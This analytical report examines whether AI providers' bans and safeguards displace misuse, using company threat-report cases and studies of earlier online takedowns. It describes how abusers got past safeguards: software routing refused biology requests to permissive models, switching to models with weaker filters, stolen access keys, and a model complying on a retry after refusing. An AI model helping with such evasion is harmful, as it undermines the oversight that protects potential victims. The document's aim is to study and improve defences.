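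Before the ban, the operator had already built a way to send requests to a competitor's model if Claude would refuse them. After the ban, the operator changed the platform so that biology requests went to more permissive models from the start. A scientist using the platform might not have noticed any refusal. In the formula from the first section, m (the share of blocked attempts that move elsewhere) would be close to 1 for these requests, because software moved them automatically. Anthropic doesn't name the other models, so it is unclear how much worse their answers were and whether any of them had open weights.

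Bans can be even less of an obstacle to a large organisation. Anthropic accuses Alibaba, the developer of the Qwen models, of training another model on Claude's answers without permission (illicit distillation). Anthropic says that when it banned a group of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, Alibaba quickly shifted its requests to a second group. Anthropic competes with Alibaba, but if its account is right, Alibaba had planned for bans and treated accounts as disposable.

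Some abusers may carry on without a model after a ban. After OpenAI banned a network that was posting about disputes in the South China Sea, journalists at Philstar.com found that some of its X accounts were still active. The network had lost one source of text but could still post. OpenAI doesn't say whether people or another model wrote the later posts.

### Moving to weaker safeguards

The case of Z.AI, the developer of GLM-5.2, provides unusual evidence of why users switch models. According to Anthropic, Z.AI first tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, but gave up after Fable's safeguards degraded the results. Its employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, expressly because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. This is displacement in the full sense,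 but it was between closed models, and one of the replacements was also Anthropic's.

Moving to a weaker model can greatly reduce the harm a person does. Anthropic describes a researcher who spent weeks planning work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters on the stronger Claude models blocked such requests, so the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with two of the weakest ones. Anthropic judged that these models gave mainly clerical help. Although the researcher kept trying, the filters seem to have lowered s, the relative harm of a moved attempt.

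Only one case of misuse in the September report, a distillation case, involved Fable or the Mythos models, Anthropic's most capable. Strong safeguards on those models may have pushed abusers towards older ones, as in the two cases above. But the general public could not use Mythos, and Fable was still new in June 2026, so abusers had little time to try it. The report also covers only selected cases that Anthropic detected.

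In two of Anthropic's cases, users combined Claude with models running on their own systems. In one, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system included a local model and could produce a report on any phone number. Anthropic's ban ended the use of Claude to work on the software but did not affect the system already in use. In the other case, a Chinese military researcher used Claude to write software for choosing which air defences to jam or attack, and connected the software to a model on an internal network.

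Anthropic doesn't name either local model, though both probably had open weights. The two users had chosen local models before they were banned, so these aren't cases of displacement either. They do show that a ban has less effect when someone uses a hosted model to build a tool and a local model to run it.

Other abusers preferred closed models even when open ones were easily available. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups that used ChatGPT to make posts and cartoons criticising American technology policy. The groups were probably in China, where OpenAI blocks access, so they had to disguise their location to use ChatGPT, though they could have used a Chinese open-weight model without doing so.

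OpenAI says it can't determine why the operators chose ChatGPT. The gap in capability described in the previous section doesn't explain much, since almost any recent model can write a short social media comment. The operators may have found it convenient to get text and images from one service, or may have been used to ChatGPT. Habit could also keep some people on a service with strong safeguards after it refuses a few of their requests.

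### Stolen access keys

An access key is a string of characters that a program sends with each request to identify the customer. Someone who steals a key can use a closed model without opening an account or going through the account check, and the key's owner gets the bill. The thief is also harder to notice because the requests appear to come from a legitimate business.

In one of Anthropic's cases, suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group stole access keys while breaking into companies. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. In another case, a French-speaking hacktivist relied entirely on stolen keys for a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks. The hacktivist tracked 42 targets and got into the systems of at least 14 of them.

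A third attacker stole keys for several companies' models from one AI business, then used similar techniques against about 30 others in four days. The attacker wanted access to an unreleased Claude model but never got it. In all these cases the keys came from Anthropic's customers, not from Anthropic.

A banned person with a stolen key can keep using the model they were banned from, so they have less need to move to an open-weight model. Anthropic doesn't say whether any of these attackers had been banned before, and they may have stolen keys mainly to save money or hide. A provider can cancel a key once someone notices the theft, but three weeks was evidently enough for several attacks.

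Resold access makes it harder to know which model someone is using. One group sold what it called cheap access to Claude but sent customers' requests to a different model and stole their login details. Anthropic also accuses Moonshot of passing almost 300,000 requests from users of its Kimi models to Claude over ten days without telling those users. Someone who left Claude for Kimi during that time might still have been getting answers from Claude.

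### A study of 832 banned accounts

Unlike individual case studies, a larger sample can show which kinds of misuse are common. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It summarised what each account had done and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. It also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which combined the threat the user posed, the model's contribution and the actual or potential damage.

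Two thirds of the accounts (560) had used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 had used it to move between computers inside a victim's network, and their average risk score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5 percent in the first half of the year to 56.1 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

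The study describes what people did before their bans, so it can't show where they went afterwards. It also probably over-represents people who stayed for a while, because the researchers included only accounts with enough detail to match to the catalogue, and someone who left after one refusal would have given them little to analyse.

Phishing fell by 8.6 percent in Anthropic's data between the two halves of the year, but the reason is hard to determine. Fraudsters may have found that an open-weight model writes phishing emails just as well, been put off by new safeguards, or become better at making their requests look innocent. The data would look much the same in each case.

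### Why a fall in abuse is hard to interpret

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company bans 100 people, each of whom would otherwise have done one more unit of harm. Over the next three months it recognises 20 of them under new accounts, where they do that harm. Detected abuse has fallen by 80 percent, but the benefit depends on what the other 80 people did:

| What the other 80 did | Returning abusers the company sees | Harm that still happens | Harm averted |
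|---|---|---|---|
| All gave up | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| Half gave up, half moved | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| All moved | 20 | 100 | 0 |
| All came back unnoticed | 20 | 100 | 0 |

The table assumes that people who move do as much harm as before (s = 1). If they did only half as much, the third row would show 40 units averted instead of none. The company has the same data in every row and could truthfully report that abuse fell by 80 percent.

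The company can conclude that at least 20 percent of the people it banned came back. The true share may be much higher, because the most skilful returning users are probably the hardest to recognise. But a threat report full of returning users doesn't show that most banned people return, because those are the ones a company can write about.

Counting accounts instead of people adds another error. One person in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news. If that person gave up after a ban, the number of abusive accounts would fall by 29, even though only one person had stopped.

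The number of new threat reports is also weak evidence of whether bans deter people. OpenAI was still finding influence operations in August 2026, when it banned a group of pro-Russia accounts (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*). A steady stream of cases could mean that bans don't deter people, or that OpenAI has become better at finding influence operations.

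### What monitoring achieves besides blocking

Monitoring would have some value even if every banned user moved elsewhere. In the ShinyHunters case, Anthropic banned accounts and also contacted victims and government authorities. A company that learns of a break-in can change its passwords and fix the vulnerability before attackers steal more data.

Monitoring can also reveal an influence operation before it reaches the public. People often use AI to plan these operations and create fake identities, so Anthropic may detect one before any social network does. Anthropic stopped one operation with about 70 fake news sites before the sites had built a real audience. Many influence operations fail to attract a real audience anyway, so it is hard to say how much difference the early ban made.

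Leads from one company help others find the rest of an operation. A tip from Meta led OpenAI to the user who wrote about African politics, and Anthropic told other AI companies how the dating-app studio was using their models. Outside researchers who track Russia's Wagner Group also gave Anthropic the tip that led it to a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic.

Companies also use what they find to improve their filters. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic updated its guard models to look for the behaviour most typical of high-risk attackers. Its investigators also found that Claude refused a request to help Chinese police monitor citizens but complied when the user tried again, and the company says it is using such failures in training.

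Providers get some of their most useful information from people who keep using a service after it refuses them. OpenAI learned about the campaign against Takaichi, and about a much larger programme of harassment, because a user it had refused came back to have reports edited. If that user had switched entirely to a local model after the first refusal, OpenAI would not have learned about the programme. A provider may therefore learn more by watching an account for a while than by banning it immediately, but the user can do more harm in the meantime.

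### Legitimate users who go elsewhere

Some security professionals complain that filters and bans push them towards local models too. For example, Hugging Face's security team turned to GLM-5.2 after hosted providers' safeguards blocked its investigation of a break-in.

The Hugging Face case is better evidence of a move caused by refusals than the forum posts ReliaQuest quoted or most of the cases involving criminals, because the order of events and the reason for the move are both known. But the team was unusually well placed to run its own model. A small security firm might put up with the refusals or do the work by hand instead.

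Anthropic addresses this through its Cyber Verification Program, which lets approved defenders use Claude for work that could serve either attack or defence. The programme should help established companies more than independent researchers, who may find it harder to prove who they are. It can't help defenders whose clients forbid sending evidence to an outside company. To judge the programme, outsiders would need to know how many people apply, how many are approved and what rejected applicants do instead.

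Complaints about excessive refusals sometimes come from people trying to evade safeguards. The operator of the covert biology platform used Claude to write much of the code that sent blocked requests elsewhere, and told Claude the code was meant to reduce unnecessary refusals. Anthropic argues that filters alone can't separate good from bad uses in advanced biology, and that providers should offer the most sensitive capabilities only to users they have verified.

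The formula from the first section leaves these users out because it counts only harmful attempts. If a filter stops ten fraudsters but also delays a hospital's response to an attack, the formula misses the harm from the delay. The filter could even increase the harm that criminals do, because defenders would have worse tools than their attackers.

### What providers could learn together

OpenAI and Anthropic already share leads about particular cases. A joint study could also check how many people banned by one company later appear at another. The companies could convert email addresses, payment details and similar identifiers into codes, then compare the codes without exchanging the original data.

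The study would also need to look at the period before each ban, because many abusers use several models at once. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 350 of 1,000 banned people have an account at another participating company a month after the ban, and that 300 of them already had it a month before the ban. Only 50 people, or 5 percent, opened a new account, though a count taken only after the ban would suggest 35 percent displacement. The other 300 could still have moved more of their abuse to the company where they already had an account, so the companies should also compare the amount of abuse before and after the ban.

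A comparison group would also help, because some of the 50 might have opened a second account even without a ban, as many ordinary users do. The companies could estimate how many from similar people they had warned but not banned, although those people probably did less serious things.

Such a study would miss anyone who returned under a completely new identity, and in stolen-key cases it might match the innocent owner instead of the thief. Wrong matches could also spread one company's mistaken ban to the whole industry, so the companies should use the results for research and not for automatic bans. The study would not reveal much about moves to open-weight models unless companies that host those models took part. Lax providers would have little reason to join, and people who run a model at home have no provider that could share data about them.

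## What happened after earlier online shutdowns

Researchers have measured displacement more thoroughly outside AI than within it. They have counted crimes near places that had become harder to rob, attacks after police seized the websites that sold them, and posts by members of banned online communities. In several cases, they could see where people went next, which AI companies usually can't.

### Crime in physical places

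Better locks and street lighting face the same objection as AI safeguards, that offenders will go elsewhere. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of such measures. These evaluations checked for displacement 574 times, since one project could look at both neighbouring streets and other types of crime. Crime moved elsewhere in 26 percent of the checks. In 27 percent, crime also fell outside the measure's target. Where crime did move, on average less of it moved than the measure had prevented.

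The 26 percent counts how often researchers found any displacement, not how much crime moved, so it is not an estimate of m (the share of blocked attempts that move elsewhere). It is also a rough figure. Two reviewers recorded whether each result was "consistent with" displacement, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* recommends using the numbers only as a general guide. An evaluation that checks only the next few streets will miss a burglar who moves across town.

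Later reviews reached similar conclusions. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*, concluded that displacement was far from inevitable and that a fall in nearby crime was more likely. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* reviewed 43 studies of larger areas, where a short move would be easier to notice, and also found that displacement was uncommon.

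Crime may fall nearby because offenders don't know exactly where a measure applies. Similarly, someone refused by one chatbot may assume that others will refuse too. But an internet user can find another provider with one search, whereas a burglar has to travel to find a new target, so displacement is probably more common online than these reviews suggest.

### Websites that sell attacks

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Many websites sell such attacks, typically for $10 to $20 a month, to customers who need little technical skill. Police believe most customers are minors. Customers commonly use the attacks to disconnect opponents from online games.

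Collier, Thomas and colleagues, in *Booting the Booters* (2019), examined how police action affected the number of attacks. They used data from decoy servers that record attacks and the running totals that the sites publish to attract customers. They estimated how many attacks to expect each week from the long-term trend and the time of year, then looked for periods with far fewer. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, in *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025), used similar methods and more data to study seizures in 2022 and 2023. The last column of the table shows the fall in attacks multiplied by its duration.

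| Action | Fall in attacks | Duration | Attacks prevented, in weeks' worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016: a large hacking forum closes its section for these services | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| April 2018: police close the largest service | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
| December 2018: the FBI seizes 15 web addresses and arrests three operators | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |
| December 2022: the FBI seizes 49 web addresses | 20–40% | About 6 weeks | 1.2–2.4 |
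| May 2023: police seize 13 more | No clear effect | None | None |

By this measure, closing the forum section prevented about six times as many attacks as closing the largest service, even though it shut down no sellers. Customers had used the forum to find and compare sellers, so its closure affected the whole market. A replacement forum attracted only about 800 members. When police closed the largest service, its customers could go to a rival. Attacks on the Netherlands also more than doubled for a month, probably in revenge against the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

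The comparison is uncertain because other arrests and a leak of customer records came shortly before the forum closed its section. Collier and colleagues also identified the falls first and then matched them to events in the news, so some matches may be coincidences.

The December 2022 figure is probably an upper limit. Attacks often fall around Christmas anyway, and the size of the fall differed between data sources. The coefficients in Vu and colleagues' models imply a fall of about 13 percent in the sites' own totals but 43 percent in one set of decoy data.

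### Where the customers went

Displacement was clearest after the December 2018 seizures, which closed two of the three largest services. The third ended up with about 60 percent of the recovering market. But some smaller services stopped working properly when too many new customers arrived at once.

In December 2022, the FBI seized the addresses of 48 services, about half of those operating. Twenty-five of the services came back, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 services seized in May 2023 returned. Most of the new addresses closely resembled the old ones, and many services announced them in chat channels, but the new addresses attracted 80 to 90 percent fewer visits than the old ones.

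Attacks still returned to their earlier level within about six weeks. Vu and colleagues suggest that new services had opened or that customers had found other methods. Visits can therefore collapse while the harm continues, so a fall in traffic to undressing sites may not mean less harm either.

The researchers also hosted the warning page that replaced the seized sites, so they could see which internet addresses visited more than one. Of 653,107 addresses, 75 percent visited only one seized site. Some of these visitors may have given up, but others may have gone straight to a service that was still running, where the researchers could not see them.

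Inconvenience alone can put customers off. When one service lost access to PayPal, only 11 percent of the customers who had paid that way switched to Bitcoin, according to a study cited by Collier and colleagues. The other 89 percent did not necessarily stop buying attacks, since they could have gone to a competitor.

The best evidence of deterrence comes from Google adverts that the UK's National Crime Agency bought from December 2017 to June 2018. The adverts told people searching for denial-of-service attacks for hire that such attacks were illegal. Attacks on UK targets stopped growing, while attacks on US targets kept rising. Growth resumed in the UK a few months after the campaign ended.

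Collier and colleagues infer that the adverts kept new customers from starting. That would lower N, the number of harmful attempts in the first section's formula, and leave fewer people to displace. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds, but later campaigns in other European countries had mixed results.

### Online drug markets

Online drug markets have also recovered from police action. Collier and colleagues cite a study of Operation Onymous, a wide-ranging police operation against these markets. For about two months, the operation reduced the number of active dealers and, to a lesser extent, drug consumption, but the study detected no lasting effect. Another study they cite found that drug markets' revenue seemed to rise after high-profile court sentences, perhaps because the news coverage advertised the markets.

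Police have sometimes made use of displacement. When they seized the AlphaBay market, many of its users moved to another, Hansa, without knowing that Dutch police were monitoring it. The National Crime Agency later set up fake attack services that warned people who registered, but these received only about 7,000 visits in two months. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters*, a summary by Cambridge researchers, argues that the fake sites also weaken trust in real ones, because customers can't tell which ones the police run.

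### Communities that Reddit closed

In 2015, Reddit banned a community devoted to mocking fat people and another devoted to racism against Black people. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, 2017) matched 25,558 members of the two communities with similar users from related communities that stayed open. After the ban, 21 percent of the first community's members stopped posting on Reddit, compared with 10 percent of their matches. For the racist community, the figures were 19 and 16 percent.

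Most members therefore stayed on Reddit, but their use of words typical of the banned communities fell by 81 to 91 percent relative to matched users, or by 59 to 82 percent when measured with a broader word list. Part of this drop may reflect the loss of the places where they had used those words most. But the hateful language did not noticeably spread to the other Reddit communities they joined. Reddit quickly banned copies of the two communities, so members had no close substitute on the site.

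Some users of the banned Reddit communities moved to a rival site where similar groups were still active. Chandrasekharan and colleagues matched the usernames of 1,536 members of the first community to accounts there. More may have moved under different names, but some of those matched may have joined the rival before the ban. The researchers concluded that the ban worked for Reddit but probably did not make the internet as a whole less hateful.

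*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) followed two communities that moved from Reddit to their own websites. Reddit banned the Incels community, made up of men who blamed their lack of romantic success on their looks and often on women, in November 2017. In February 2020, it stopped most members of The_Donald, a community of Donald Trump supporters, from posting.

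Daily posts immediately dropped by an amount equal to 73 percent of the earlier average for Incels and 55 percent for The_Donald. However, posting on both new sites then increased. The study's totals for the 120 days before and after each move give a different picture from the initial drop:

| Community | Measure | On Reddit, before | On its own site, after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The_Donald | People who posted | 80,002 | 38,510 | −52% |
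| The_Donald | Posts and comments | 2,954,705 | 2,670,797 | −10% |
| Incels | People who posted | 18,088 | 2,270 | −87% |
| Incels | Posts and comments | 358,053 | 410,903 | +15% |

The new Incels site had only about an eighth as many people posting as the Reddit community, but they wrote more in total. The value of m therefore depends heavily on whether it counts people or their activity. The community had been growing quickly and would probably have posted even more if it had stayed on Reddit, so the increase in posts doesn't mean that the ban backfired. On The_Donald's site, much of the later growth seems to have been a reaction to the killing of George Floyd in May 2020.

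Most of the people who moved had already been very active. The 286 Incels members found using the same name on both sites had averaged 320 posts each on Reddit, compared with 20 for all users. After the move, most of the heaviest posters in both communities posted less than before.

The content became more extreme in only one of the communities. Among members of The_Donald who kept their usernames, the share of posts that an automated classifier rated toxic rose by about a third. The change for Incels was small enough to be due to chance. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues chose these communities partly because moderators or other leading members had organised both moves, so the results may not apply to communities whose members scatter.

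### Piracy

People who download films illegally can usually buy the same films, so researchers can measure whether some switch to buying them. Kamachee and colleagues cite Smith (2023), who concluded that removing links to pirated material from search results raises legal sales by 11 to 14 percent. They also cite research in which moving piracy sites lower in search results led people towards legal sources. In both cases, the pirated copies stayed online but were harder to find.

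The share of pirates who switched to buying can be much smaller than the 12 percent rise in sales. If a hypothetical film had 100 buyers and 300 pirates, 12 extra sales would mean that only 4 percent of the pirates had become buyers. Sales figures don't show how many of the others gave up on the film and how many found another illegal copy.

Piracy also differs from most AI misuse because people who pirate can usually buy the same thing legally. Someone who wants a fake nude of a classmate has no legal version to buy, so making the tools harder to find can't redirect them to one. It could still stop people who aren't willing to search for long.

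### What made people more likely to move

People with a strong motive seem more likely to resume their activity after a shutdown. The most active members of the Reddit communities were more likely to follow them to a new site, and drug dealers, who had an income to protect, returned within months. But activity is only a rough sign of motive, since the most active members were also the most likely to hear about the new site.

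People also moved more readily when a close substitute was available. In 2018, customers of the seized attack services could buy much the same product from the largest service still operating. Members of the communities that Reddit banned in 2015 had nowhere else on the site to behave as they had before, and most of them stopped using the banned communities' language there.

Users also have to be able to find the substitute easily. Closing a forum section and removing search results both had an effect, though neither eliminated any sellers or pirated films. Even a service that returned within a day at a nearly identical address lost most of its visitors.

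An organised community can make its new site much easier to find. Moderators of The_Donald built a replacement site in advance and advertised it at the top of their Reddit page. But telling users about a new site did not always keep them, as the attack services also gave customers their new addresses and still lost most of their traffic.

None of the studies varied these conditions one at a time, so they can't show which matters most.

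### How far the comparison applies to AI

Undressing sites and chatbots sold to criminals resemble attack services in that they charge small fees, require little skill and sometimes resell another company's system. Among the seized attack services, ten suppliers handled 97 percent of the automated orders from other programs. If police seized the leading undressing sites, a recovery within weeks would therefore be a reasonable guess. Acting against search results, forums and payment methods at the same time might prolong the effect.

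A downloaded model is harder to act against than an attack service. After a seizure, an attack service can't sell anything until its operator sets it up again, but a downloaded model keeps working.

A person can also use a local model without anyone else taking part, whereas a drug buyer needs a seller and someone who posts hateful jokes usually wants an audience. Both Reddit communities attracted fewer newcomers after they moved, which made them less useful to people who wanted a large audience, but a local model works just as well if everyone else stops using it. Other people still help by publishing guides and add-ons, and an organised group saved many of the models that Civitai deleted in 2025.

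Private use also limits what police can do. They can frighten customers of attack services by setting up fake ones, because buying an attack means trusting a stranger. People who run a model at home have to trust whoever published the file, but they don't have to deal with anyone after downloading it.

This kind of displacement would also be harder to measure. Vu and colleagues noticed when attacks returned because they could count them without knowing which service had sold them. Researchers have no similar way to count scam emails written on private laptops.

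On the other hand, running a model takes suitable equipment and some skill, which many customers of attack services would probably lack. They were paying to avoid technical work, and few took even simple precautions. Buying an attack is illegal in most countries, but only about 2 percent of visits to the seized sites came through a public proxy or similar service that hid the visitor's internet address.

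People like these are more likely to pay for a ready-made service than to set up their own model, and police can shut down that service even if nobody can withdraw the model it runs on.
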